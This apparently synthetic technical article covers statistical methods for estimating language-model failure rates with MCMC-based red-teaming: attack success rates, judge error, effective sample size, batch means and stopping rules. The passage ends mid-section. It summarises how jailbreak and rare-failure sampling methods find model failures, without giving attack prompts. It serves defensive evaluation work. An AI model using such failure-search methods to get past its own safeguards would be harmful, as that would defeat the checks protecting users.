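# Effective sample size and stopping rules for language-model failure rates estimated by Markov chain Monte Carlo red-teaming

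## What a failure rate from a chain of prompts measures

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by looking for inputs that make it misbehave. For language models, researchers have automated much of this work. One program writes the prompts, the model answers them, and a second program marks each answer as acceptable or not. Some of these methods choose prompts by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of sampling algorithms that usually make each new sample by randomly altering the last one. Consecutive test cases therefore tend to resemble each other, and ten thousand of them may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones. That smaller number is called the effective sample size (ESS). The ESS needed to report a failure rate to a stated precision can mostly be calculated, but the calculation requires a clearly defined quantity to estimate, and researchers often leave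 that quantity vague when they report red-teaming results.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input text, called the prompt, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws a token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. The same prompt can therefore get a different response each time, unless the software always takes the most likely token (sampling "at temperature 0"). The probability of a whole response, or completion, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). A judge then returns 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model or,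 for computer code, a program that scans for security flaws.

Write x for the prompt, y for the response and J for the judge. The failure rate is

θ = E[ J(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from M(· | x),

where E is the expectation, M(· | x) is the model's distribution of responses to x, and D is the reference distribution, meaning the distribution of prompts that the rate is about. Since J is only ever 0 or 1, its expectation is a probability. It helps to split the average in two. Each prompt has its own failure rate θ(x), taken over the model's random responses, and θ is the average of θ(x) over D.

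D is therefore part of the definition of θ, and changing D can change θ for the same model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) specifies D completely. It uses eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters, and counts a failure when the model ranks one particular token as the most likely next token. Users don't type such prompts, but every estimate can be checked by brute-force sampling. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) is closer to practice. It averages per-prompt failure rates over 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model, then multiplies by query volume to forecast incidents in deployment. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the 90 prompts resemble real queries. The forecast also depends on J. GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.10%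 of the time and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse much more often, at 14.14%, so which model is worse depends on which of these behaviors counts as a failure.

### Attack success rate is a different quantity

Most red-teaming papers report an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because an ASR is usually the fraction of attack *goals* achieved, and papers allow different numbers of tries per goal. In one comparison they re-examine, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89 and an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, had 0.31, but the first was measured with 392 responses per goal and the second with only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so comparing these two ASRs is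 not a fair way to rank the methods.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the attack success rate with one attempt per goal (ASR@1) from the rate for the best of N attempts (ASR@N). ASR@1 is close to θ, since it is a failure rate whose reference distribution is the prompts the attack produces. ASR@N is less similar to θ. With independent attempts, a goal whose failure rate is θ(x) yields at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − θ(x))^N, and ASR@N averages this over goals. The average depends on how θ(x) varies as well as on its mean. Suppose two models both have a θ of 1%. If the first fails 1% of the time on every goal, its ASR@90 is about 60%. If the second always fails on 1% of goals and never on the rest, its ASR@90 is still 1%. For the same reason, the ranking of attacks can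 change with N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a method based on simple text changes had a lower success rate than a rival method at one attempt but a higher one at fifteen.

Repetition alone can move an ASR across most of its range. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2. None succeeded in their main benchmark, but when they drew 100 responses to each request, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, and a stricter judge counted half.

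Someone worried about a patient attacker may well want ASR@N. But it is a maximum over attempts, whereas θ is an average, and the theory behind MCMC error bars covers averages along a chain.

### How Metropolis–Hastings draws a sample

The most common MCMC method is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Robert, 2015) compares it to viewing a painting in a blacked-out museum by torchlight, one small patch at a time. The algorithm needs a target distribution π, the distribution the tester wants to sample from, and a proposal q, a rule for suggesting the next state given the current one. For a chain over prompts, the proposal might replace one token or use a language model to rephrase the prompt.

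1. From the current prompt x, draw a candidate x′ from q(x′ | x).
2. Compute the acceptance probability, min{ 1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / [ π(x) q(x′ | x) ] }.
3. With that probability, move to x′. Otherwise stay at x, and enter x in the record a second time.

The target π appears in step 2 only as a ratio, so any constant factor in it cancels. This is useful because a tester can often score one prompt relative to another without being able to add up the scores of all possible prompts. The two q terms correct for proposals that make some moves more likely than their reverses, and they cancel if the proposal is symmetric.

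The method depends on the repetition in step 3. Take two prompts, A and B, with target probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a proposal that always suggests the other prompt. The chain always moves from B to A, but it moves from A to B with probability 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the chain is at A with probability 0.8, the probability of a move from A to B is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the probability of a move from B to A is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These are equal, so the proportions don't change. A tester who recorded only the accepted moves would get the list A, B, A, B and wrongly conclude that each prompt has probability 0.5.

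A distribution that a step of the chain leaves unchanged in this way is called the chain's stationary distribution. Metropolis–Hastings has π as its stationary distribution by construction. If the proposals can eventually reach every region where π has mass, averages along the chain converge to averages under π from any starting point. This convergence can be slow. In one of Robert's examples, a chain with very small proposed moves took more than 9,000 different values in 10,000 steps, yet explored only one of the target's several peaks.

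The early part of a chain also reflects where it began. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), a textbook, shows a chain that starts at 20 when nearly all of the target distribution lies between −3 and 3. The chain takes about 300 steps to reach that range, and the book suggests discarding those steps, which are called the burn-in or warm-up. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) explain that the warm-up mainly reduces the bias from a poor start, while the steps after it reduce the variance. As a first guess, they give each phase about half the run.

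### When a chain is worth running

If the tester can already draw independently from the target, there is usually no reason to run a Markov chain. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* notes that if the proposals come straight from the target, the algorithm accepts all of them and becomes ordinary independent sampling. With other standard proposals, the chain tends to need more terms to reach a given variance, which Robert calls a loss of efficiency. This happens because rejected moves repeat the previous state and accepted moves often land near it. A chain can sometimes do better than independent sampling. *Nested $\hat R$* (2021) gives an example with four draws whose neighbours are negatively correlated, and their average has variance 0.11, compared with 0.25 for four independent draws. A sampler that rephrases a prompt or swaps one token is unlikely to behave like that.

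In red-teaming, the tester can very often sample the reference distribution directly. It may be a file of logged requests, a template with random slots, or the output of another model that writes prompts. Responses are even easier to sample, because the tester only has to run the model. Unless the tester can score prompts under the reference distribution but cannot generate them, a standard chain aimed at D will probably estimate θ worse than the same number of fresh draws.

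Chains become attractive when failures are rare. Wu and Hilton put the lowest probability that n independent draws can measure at about 1/n. Well below that, the sample almost always contains no failures, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. In their experiments, the true probabilities ran from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ and each method had 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000. Even at a probability of 10⁻⁵, that many independent samples would contain fewer than one failure on average. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that rare but severe failures become practically significant at deployment scale, and that direct sampling is a very inefficient way to estimate them.

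The remedy is to aim the chain at a tilted distribution, which gives more weight than D does to failures, or to cases that score close to failure. Wu and Hilton use

π(x) ∝ D(x) · exp( s(x) / T ),

where s(x) is the model's raw score for the unwanted token and T is a temperature that sets the strength of the tilt. A large T leaves π close to D, and a small T concentrates it on high-scoring prompts. This distribution has no simple sampler of its own, which is why they need Metropolis–Hastings. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the same work from the Alignment Research Center, adds that the score has to depend on the whole prompt, since some outputs arise only from particular combinations of tokens.

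Without reweighting, the share of failures along a tilted chain does not estimate how often failures occur under D. Suppose 1% of prompts under D always fail and the others never do, and the tilt multiplies the weight of each failing prompt by 99. Failing prompts then make up half of the tilted distribution, so a chain that samples it perfectly will show a failure share of 50%. To recover θ = 1%, the tester has to reweight the samples so that each failure counts for 1/99 as much as each pass. A high unweighted share is still good evidence that the chain finds failures.

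### Chains over prompts and chains over responses

The literature uses two kinds of chain, which estimate different things. In one kind, the prompt chain, each state is a prompt. Wu and Hilton's sampler changes one token of the prompt per step, and because their models run at temperature 0, a given prompt either always produces a failure or never does. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a chain over ordinary coding requests. A language model proposes each new prompt by rephrasing the current one, and a security scanner checks the resulting code. The chain's target is the product of the probability that a user enters a prompt and the probability that the resulting code is vulnerable. Because the tested model's responses to the same prompt vary, the sampler has to estimate the second probability from repeated responses at each prompt. These responses are independent samples,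 although the prompts in the chain are correlated.

In a response chain, the prompt stays fixed and the state is the model's answer. Dorman and colleagues cut the current completion at some token, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. After reweighting, the chain gives an estimate of θ(x) for that single prompt. However precise this estimate is, a tester who wants θ must still average over a sample of prompts.

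The two kinds of chain also differ in where the reference distribution comes from. A response chain uses the model's own distribution of answers, which the tester can compute exactly, token by token. For a prompt chain, someone has to choose the distribution. Einstein and colleagues assume that all fluent prompts are equally likely, which keeps the calculation tractable but is surely false of real users.

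### Errors that the effective sample size leaves out

ESS concerns sampling error, the scatter in an estimate that comes from running a finite chain. Margossian and Gelman stress that ESS is a property of stationary chains and does not account for bias left over from the starting point.

The judge is another source of error. Let α be the true failure rate, as a careful expert would assess it. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a judge reports will on average be

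θ = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Rare failures make the second term dangerous. If α is 0.1% and the judge catches every failure but flags 1% of acceptable responses, θ comes out at 1.1%, eleven times too high. A longer chain will home in on 1.1% with growing precision. Reweighting cannot repair this either, since it corrects how much each response counts and leaves the labels alone.

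Real judges have higher error rates than that example assumes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested several on 596 responses with human labels. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the true failures, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks written in less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the refusal-phrase judge and 2.7% under the stricter one. They read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes how methods that generate many candidates accumulate false positives. A chain tilted towards a judge's score is exposed to the same problem, because the tilt favours whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes.

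Finally, D may be the wrong distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published set of supposedly harmful ones, all meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly allowed. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that their fitted parameters are specific to the chosen set of queries and may change if that set does. A prompt chain that treats all fluent requests as equally likely has the same weakness. Users may type some of those requests a thousand times more often than others, and running the chain for longer will not reveal this.

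## How correlation shrinks the sample: a two-state chain of passes and failures

A tester can usually estimate sampling error from the chain's own output, unlike the error from a biased judge or a badly chosen reference distribution. Suppose for simplicity that the chain's target is the reference distribution, so the samples need no reweighting, and that the burn-in is over. Let Yᵢ be the judge's verdict at step i, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate of the failure rate θ is the average θ̂ = (Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n.

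If the verdicts were independent, the variance of θ̂ would be θ(1−θ)/n. In a chain, each pair of steps also contributes a covariance. Once the chain is stationary, this covariance depends only on the distance k between the two steps, and a run of n steps contains n − k pairs at distance k. With ρₖ for the correlation between verdicts k steps apart, the variance becomes

Var(θ̂) = [θ(1−θ)/n] · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1.

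*Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives this formula for averages in general. When n is much larger than the distance over which verdicts stay correlated, 1 − k/n is close to 1 wherever ρₖ matters, and the second bracket approaches the autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρₖ, with the sum now running over all k ≥ 1.

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would give this variance. Setting θ(1−θ)/ESS equal to θ(1−θ)τ/n gives ESS = n/τ. A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), derives it the same way and gives the example of τ = 20, where about 20 chain samples give as much information as one independent sample.

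τ describes the correlation between verdicts, which can differ from the correlation between prompts, so a tester can't infer τ from how similar the prompts look. If a model fails on 1% of responses whatever the prompt, and the tester draws a fresh response at every step, the verdicts are independent and τ = 1, even if consecutive prompts differ by a single token.

### The central limit theorem and its conditions

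To turn a variance into a confidence interval, the tester also needs to know the shape of the error. The Markov chain central limit theorem (CLT) supplies it. As n grows,

√n (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, σ²), where σ² = θ(1−θ)τ.

The error is thus approximately normal, the Monte Carlo standard error is σ/√n, and θ̂ ± 1.96σ/√n is an approximate 95% interval.

The theorem requires that the quantity being averaged not take extreme values too often and that the chain approach its target fast enough. Vats, Flegal and Jones (2017) state one version in *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* and extend it to several rates estimated at once. For some δ > 0, the quantity must have a finite moment of order 2 + δ, and the gap between the chain's distribution after n steps and the target must shrink like n⁻ᵐ, with m greater than (2 + δ)/δ. A verdict is either 0 or 1, so all its moments are finite,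 δ can be arbitrarily large, and any m above 1 is enough. Many proofs establish a stronger condition, geometric ergodicity, in which the gap shrinks exponentially. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* includes a theorem that if a geometrically ergodic chain is also reversible, as Metropolis–Hastings chains are, the quantity being averaged needs only a finite variance.

Prompts of bounded length meet these conditions almost automatically because there are finitely many of them, about 10⁹⁴ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions. Jones (2008), in *On the Markov Chain Central Limit Theorem*, notes that chains on finite spaces converge exponentially fast, so a CLT holds. He assumes that the chain can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period (occasional rejections are enough to prevent that). The rule for moving must also stay the same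 throughout the run. But Jones adds that on a large space the constant governing the speed of convergence may be too small to be useful. If so, the CLT holds only for runs far longer than anyone will make.

*Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) gives an example that suggests what can happen when the conditions fail. The target was an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the proposals came from an exponential with mean 0.2. This sampler rarely proposes large values and tends to get stuck when it reaches one. After about 323,700 steps, its estimate of the mean was 0.778, yet the software reported an ESS of 1,166. The average of 1,166 independent draws would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the estimate was off by more than seven standard errors. It's often hard to prove that a particular chain lacks a CLT. *Ergodic Central limit theorem for subgeometric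 Markov chains* (2025) provides new necessary conditions for slowly converging chains, and says there were still very few practical general results of this kind.

In a long enough run, the bias from a poor starting point becomes negligible because it shrinks like 1/n, while the standard error shrinks like 1/√n. Geyer explains in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that, under a mild condition, a CLT that holds from one starting distribution holds from all of them, with the same σ².

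### A chain that can be solved exactly

Suppose the verdicts themselves form a Markov chain, in which a pass is followed by a failure with probability a, and a failure by a pass with probability b. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance, so (1−θ)a = θb, which gives θ = a/(a+b).

To find the correlations, let pₖ be the probability of a failure k steps after a failure. One more step gives

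pₖ₊₁ = pₖ(1−b) + (1−pₖ)a = a + (1−a−b)pₖ.

Subtracting θ from both sides leaves pₖ₊₁ − θ = (1−a−b)(pₖ − θ), so the excess probability of failure shrinks by the factor 1−a−b at every step. It starts at 1−θ, because p₀ = 1. The covariance of two verdicts k steps apart is θ(pₖ − θ), which equals θ(1−θ)(1−a−b)ᵏ. Hence

ρₖ = (1−a−b)ᵏ and, summing the geometric series, τ = (2−a−b)/(a+b).

With θ = 1% and b = 0.1, failures come in runs that average ten prompts, as might happen if a sampler finds a failing request and spends several steps rewording it. The balance condition gives a ≈ 0.00101, and τ is about 18.8. A run of 10,000 prompts therefore estimates the failure rate about as precisely as 530 independent prompts would. The 95% half-width is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/530), or about 0.85 percentage points. A tester who treated the prompts as independent would report a half-width of 0.20 percentage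 points.

Counting runs of failures gives the same answer more intuitively. The chain begins a new run about once every 1,000 steps, so 10,000 prompts contain about 100 failures, grouped into only about ten runs. Both the number of runs and their lengths vary by chance, which gives the failure count a standard deviation of about 43, compared with 10 for independent prompts. With so few runs, the normal approximation is rough, and the true distribution of θ̂ has a longer tail on the high side. Shorter tests can miss the failures altogether. In 1,000 steps, this chain has a 36% chance of recording no failure, compared with about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 independent prompts.

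A chain can have a short burn-in and still give an imprecise estimate. Starting from a failure, this chain needs only 65 steps before the probability of a failure is within 0.1 percentage points of θ. A tester who discards those 65 steps and runs 10,000 more could still have an interval from 0.15% to 1.85%.

The example also illustrates Jones's warning about constants. If θ stays at 1% but b falls to 0.0001, the average run of failures lasts 10,000 steps. The chain still has two states and satisfies the CLT, but τ is now about 19,800, so by the formula 10,000 prompts are worth about half of one independent prompt.

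### Why real verdicts may be more correlated than this

A real sequence of verdicts need not be Markov, even when the sequence of prompts is. The next prompt depends only on the current prompt, but a verdict of "failure" doesn't identify the current prompt. Some failing prompts may have mostly passing neighbours, while others are inside a large cluster of failures. In that case, the length of the current run of failures helps predict whether the next prompt will also fail.

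Fitting a two-state chain can greatly overstate the ESS when failures differ in how long they last. Suppose that failing prompts are of two sorts, scattered and clustered, each with probability 0.5% under the target. The chain leaves scattered failures with probability 0.19 per step and clustered failures with probability 0.01, and never moves directly between the two sorts. The average chance of leaving a failure is then 0.1, so pass-to-failure and failure-to-pass moves are exactly as frequent as before, and ρ₁ is unchanged. But clustered failures last 100 steps on average, so the correlation between distant verdicts is much higher. A calculation like the one above gives τ ≈ 103. The same 10,000 prompts now have an ESS of about 97, and the half-width is 2.0 percentage points, twice the failure rate. A two-state chain fitted to the observed transitions would overstate the ESS more than fivefold.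 About 60% of runs of this length would never visit the cluster, and no calculation on their verdicts alone could reveal that it exists.

Raftery and Lewis's 1992 method, which Roy reviews, handles verdict sequences that are not Markov by thinning them. It keeps every k-th verdict, with k large enough that the thinned sequence is approximately Markov, and then applies the two-state formulas. Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015), in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)*, apply the method to models of gene networks. Their formula for the required run length contains ab(2−a−b)/(a+b)³, which is the σ² of the two-state chain. They corrected two slips in the original formulas, and they warn that a poor choice of initial run length can bias the results, because a and b are estimated from that run. This bias is hard to avoid when failures are rare, because a short initial run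 may contain only one transition into failure, or none.

### Estimating σ² with batch means

A safer approach is to estimate σ² from the verdicts without assuming they follow a two-state chain. *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Geyer, 1992) argues for basing all inference on one long run and estimating the error with standard methods from time-series analysis and operations research. Batch means is the simplest of these methods.

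1. Cut the run of n verdicts into m consecutive batches of length ℓ.
2. Compute the failure rate θ̂ⱼ in each batch.
3. Estimate σ² by σ̂² = [ℓ/(m−1)] Σ (θ̂ⱼ − θ̂)².
4. Divide by θ̂(1−θ̂) to get an estimate of τ, and divide n by that to get the ESS.

The idea is that a batch is a small version of the whole run. If ℓ is large, the variance of a batch's failure rate is close to σ²/ℓ, so multiplying the observed variance by ℓ recovers σ². If ℓ is too small, the batches cut through the runs of failures. Correlation between verdicts in different batches then drops out of the calculation, and σ̂² comes out too low. The exact size of the error follows from the variance formula at the start of this section, with ℓ in place of n. For the two-state chain with θ = 1%, b = 0.1 and 10,000 prompts, the expected value of σ̂² leads to these results:

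| Batch length | Apparent τ | Apparent ESS | Apparent 95% half-width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 2,350 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 880 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 17.0 | 590 | 0.80 |
| 464 | 18.4 | 540 | 0.84 |
| Exact value | 18.8 | 530 | 0.85 |

Batches of 21 are slightly longer than the autocorrelation time τ, but the ESS estimated from them is still about two-thirds too large, so batches have to be several times longer than τ.

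Very long batches leave few batches from which to estimate a variance. Flegal and Jones (2010), in *Batch means and spectral variance estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo*, show that the batch length that best balances bias against noise grows in proportion to n^(1/3), with a constant that depends on the correlations. For the chain in the table, their formula gives an optimal batch length of about 96, while leaving out the constant would wrongly give 10,000^(1/3), or about 21.

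Flegal and Jones also measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. They used a simple numerical chain in which each value is 0.95 times the last plus random noise, which gives τ = 39, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. With n = 10,000 steps, the intervals contained the true value 77% of the time for batches of length n^(1/3), 92% for n^(1/2) and 93% for n^(2/3). When the correlation between successive values was 0.5, all three lengths did well. Flegal and Jones recommend n^(1/2) as a default. Geyer prefers to choose the number of batches first, recommending 20 to 30, and to make each batch as long as the run then allows.

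Rare failures are probably harder to measure than these experiments suggest. In the two-state example with batches of 100, about 90 of the 100 batches contain no failure, so σ̂² depends almost entirely on the other ten or so. The usual formula, which treats batch averages as normal, puts the standard deviation of σ̂² at about 14% of its value, but a rough calculation for this chain gives about 75%. The errors in θ̂ and σ̂² also tend to go in the same direction, so a run that happens to contain few failures gives a low failure rate and a narrow interval around it, which can make an unsafe model look safe.

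Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia (2024), in *Implementing MCMC*, describe a partial remedy for short batches called the "lugsail" correction. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, so halving the batch length roughly doubles it. Doubling the full-length estimate and subtracting the half-length estimate cancels most of the bias. In the table's example, lengths of 100 and 50 give 2 × 17.04 − 15.29 ≈ 18.8, almost exactly the true τ. For correlations of 0.95 and above, they recommend subtracting the estimate from batches one-third as long instead. This version is designed to overestimate τ, which protects against stopping too soon. Both versions make the estimate noisier, and neither can help much if the run contains only a handful of failures.

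### Working from the correlations directly

Although σ² is a sum of covariances, we can't estimate it by estimating every covariance from the run and adding them up. With the usual estimates, the sum over all positive and negative distances is exactly zero, because deviations from the sample average add up to zero. The useful estimates are at short distances, and the rest are mostly noise.

Spectral estimators handle this by giving each estimated covariance a weight that falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at a chosen cutoff. The cutoff plays the same role as the batch length, so a cutoff that is too short also makes the ESS look too large. A common version, with weights that fall linearly, is nearly identical to batch means with overlapping batches. For large n, overlapping reduces the estimate's variance to two-thirds of that for ordinary batch means. Flegal and Jones found the methods broadly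 similar in practice, but on balance recommend a spectral estimator whose weights follow a cosine curve (the Tukey–Hanning window), with a cutoff of n^(1/2).

Initial-sequence estimators choose the cutoff from the data. They add neighbouring covariances in pairs, at distances 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Geyer proved that for a reversible chain these pair sums are positive and steadily decreasing. An estimated pair sum that is zero or negative must therefore be noise, and the estimator stops there. The pairing is necessary because single covariances can be negative even in a reversible chain. In the two-state chain this happens when a + b exceeds 1, which makes the verdicts tend to alternate. RDocumentation's *initseq*, the manual page for a software implementation, warns that the variance estimate can occasionally be negative if the run is far too short.

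A Metropolis–Hastings step is reversible, meaning that it balances moves from A to B against moves from B to A. A sampler built from several such steps may not be. For example, a prompt sampler that updates token positions in a fixed order from left to right is generally not reversible. Choosing the position at random each time preserves reversibility. The positivity theorem doesn't apply to irreversible samplers, a point that *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of a family of samplers used in Bayesian statistics, makes about methods that are irreversible by design. Batch means and spectral estimators can still be used in such cases.

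When the chain is reversible, the initial-sequence method can also correct the variance estimate from batches that were too short. Geyer shows this with 10,000 steps of a numerical chain whose correlation between neighbours is 0.99. Its τ is 199, so the run is worth about 50 independent draws. Plain batch means with a batch length of 50 gave a σ² of 2,029, while the initial-sequence method gave 7,468 from the full output and 7,576 from the same short batches. The method can add back the correlation between batches because the batch averages of a reversible chain still satisfy the positivity theorem.

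Computing time is a minor concern when choosing an estimator for red-teaming. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia timed the estimators on 200,000 steps of a credit-risk model with 19 coefficients. Batch means took 0.1 seconds, a spectral estimator 0.9 seconds and an initial-sequence estimator 16.4 seconds. Plain batch means put the ESS at 1.89% of the run length, the initial-sequence method at 1.76% and the overshooting lugsail version at 1.72%. Since 200,000 calls to a language model take far longer than sixteen seconds, a tester can compute several of these estimates and report the smallest ESS.

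## When to stop: the number of effective samples a stated precision needs

A tester who can estimate the ESS during a run can also use it to decide when to stop. The usual alternatives are to fix the number of steps beforehand or to run until a convergence diagnostic looks satisfactory. Flegal and Gong (2013), in *Relative fixed-width stopping rules for Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations*, object that such diagnostics give no information about the accuracy of the estimate. They recommend computing a confidence interval as the chain runs and stopping once the interval is narrow enough.

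### Three definitions of "narrow enough"

Let w = 2 × 1.96 σ̂/√n be the full width of the 95% interval, and let ε be a tolerance that the tester chooses. Flegal and Gong compare three rules:

- The absolute rule stops when w ≤ ε.
- The relative-magnitude rule stops when w ≤ ε θ̂.
- The relative-standard-deviation rule stops when w ≤ ε λ̂, where λ̂ estimates the standard deviation λ of the quantity being averaged. For a single verdict, λ = √(θ(1−θ)).

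Since σ² = λ²τ, the last condition amounts to 2 × 1.96 √(τ/n) ≤ ε, or

ESS = n/τ ≥ 4 × 1.96²/ε².

The required ESS no longer depends on the failure rate, so ε = 0.05 always requires an ESS of about 6,146. Gong and Flegal (2014) use this equivalence for models with many parameters in *A practical sequential stopping rule for high-dimensional MCMC*. They stop once the smallest ESS among the parameters reaches that number.

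The tolerances in this table are set so that all three rules roughly agree at a failure rate of 1%, but the rules diverge widely as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate θ | ESS for ±0.25 percentage points (absolute) | ESS for ε = 0.05 (relative standard deviation) | ESS for ±25% of θ (relative magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55,300 | 6,146 | 553 |
| 1% | 6,090 | 6,146 | 6,090 |
| 0.1% | 614 | 6,146 | 61,400 |
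| 0.01% | 61 | 6,146 | 615,000 |

At θ = 0.1%, the absolute rule requires 614 effective samples, which would contain 0.6 failures on average. That may be enough to tell whether the rate is below, say, 5%, but it gives little information about the rate itself. The relative-magnitude rule is close to a rule for collecting a fixed number of failures. For ±25%, it requires about 61 failures among the effective samples, however many samples that takes.

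Flegal and Gong prefer the relative-standard-deviation rule with Bayesian statistics in mind. There the chain usually samples plausible values of an unknown parameter, and λ is the uncertainty about that parameter that would remain after an infinitely long run, so it makes sense to stop when the simulation error is small relative to λ. They also warn that the relative-magnitude rule is invalid when the true value is zero and can behave badly near zero. They fitted a regression to survey data about a freshwater eel, in which some of the estimated quantities are close to zero. At the loosest setting, the run length under the relative-magnitude rule averaged 37,667 steps, with a standard deviation of about 35,000. Under the relative-standard-deviation rule, the average was 24,404 steps and the standard deviation was 1,400.

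The first argument doesn't apply to failure rates, because λ here is just the spread of individual verdicts, which doesn't help anyone decide whether a model is safe. The warning about zero still applies, and it matters most when a run contains no failures.

### Coverage when the verdicts decide the run length

An ordinary 95% interval is designed for an n fixed in advance. A stopping rule ends the run when σ̂ is low, which sometimes happens only by chance. Coverage, the proportion of runs in which the final interval contains the true value, may therefore fall below 95%.

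Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Validity of Sequential Stopping Rules for Stochastic Simulations*, give general conditions under which coverage still approaches its nominal level as ε shrinks to zero. Flegal and Gong extend the argument to the relative-standard-deviation rule.

1. Suppose σ̂ converges to σ, and λ̂ to λ, with probability 1. Then √n · w settles down to 2 × 1.96 σ, and the stopping time N satisfies ε√N → 2 × 1.96 σ/λ. So N is random, but for small ε it is nearly always within a few percent of the fixed number 4 × 1.96² τ/ε².
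2. Suppose also that a functional central limit theorem holds. This is a stronger version of the CLT, which describes the whole path of the running total and not just its value at one n. The theorem implies that the scaled error changes little over a relatively short stretch of steps. The error at the random time N therefore has almost the same distribution as the error at the fixed number.
3. The coverage at N then tends to 95%.

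The argument requires σ̂ to converge to σ with probability 1. Glynn and Whitt also show that it isn't enough for σ̂ to be probably close to σ at each large n, because such an estimator could still dip from time to time, and the rule would stop the run at the first dip. Batch means can provide this convergence if both the number and the length of the batches grow with the run.

The results above describe the limit as the tolerance ε approaches zero, but tolerances used in practice are larger than zero. Singham and Schruben (2012), in *Finite-Sample Performance of Absolute Precision Stopping Rules*, calculated the coverage of absolute rules for independent, normally distributed data. For the usual settings, coverage was mostly below the nominal level, even without correlation or non-normality to lower it. They found that raising the confidence level used inside the rule worked better than reducing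 ε.

Stopping early could well be worse with failure verdicts than with independent normal data. In the normal case, the average at the stopping time doesn't depend on the earlier variance estimates, so stopping early makes the average noisier without biasing it. With verdicts, θ̂ and σ̂ tend to be low together, so an absolute rule biases the estimate downward. A relative-magnitude rule tends to stop just after a burst of failures, which biases the estimate slightly upward. For a safety test, overestimating the failure rate is surely better than underestimating it. The relative-standard-deviation rule depends mainly on the estimate of τ, so it stops too soon when that estimate is too low.

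The main safeguard against stopping too early is a minimum run length n*. Testers enforce it by adding a term to w and comparing the sum with the tolerance. The term is large enough to prevent stopping up to step n*, and is 1/n afterwards. Flegal and Gong used minimum lengths from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps in their experiments, and Roy reports a suggestion that 10,000 works well. Vats and colleagues propose setting n* to at least the ESS that the rule requires. This requires no extra steps for a positively correlated chain, because its true ESS is smaller than n.

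These minimums can be far too short for rare failures, though. If failures in the two-state chain still last ten prompts on average but the failure rate is 0.1%, about 37% of runs of 10,000 prompts contain no failure, as do 54% of runs of 6,146 prompts. A minimum number of separate streaks of failures would probably protect the tester better than a minimum number of steps.

Checking the rule less often also helps, since each check is another chance to stop on an estimate that is low by chance. Vats and colleagues checked only when the run had grown by 10% since the last check.

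With reasonable settings, the loss of coverage can be small. Flegal and Gong applied all three rules to a well-behaved sampler for an exponential distribution, with 2,000 repetitions and 90% intervals. Coverage for the mean was between 88% and 90% in every case, while the average run length grew from about 2,400 steps at ε = 0.10 to 54,000 at ε = 0.02. Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% from verdicts is much harder.

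### Several rates at once

Red-teaming reports often give separate failure rates for several categories of harm. Let p be the number of rates the tester reports, regardless of prompt length. If the tester reports a single failure rate, p = 1 whether the chain edits 20 tokens or 2,000, although longer prompts may well lead to a larger τ.

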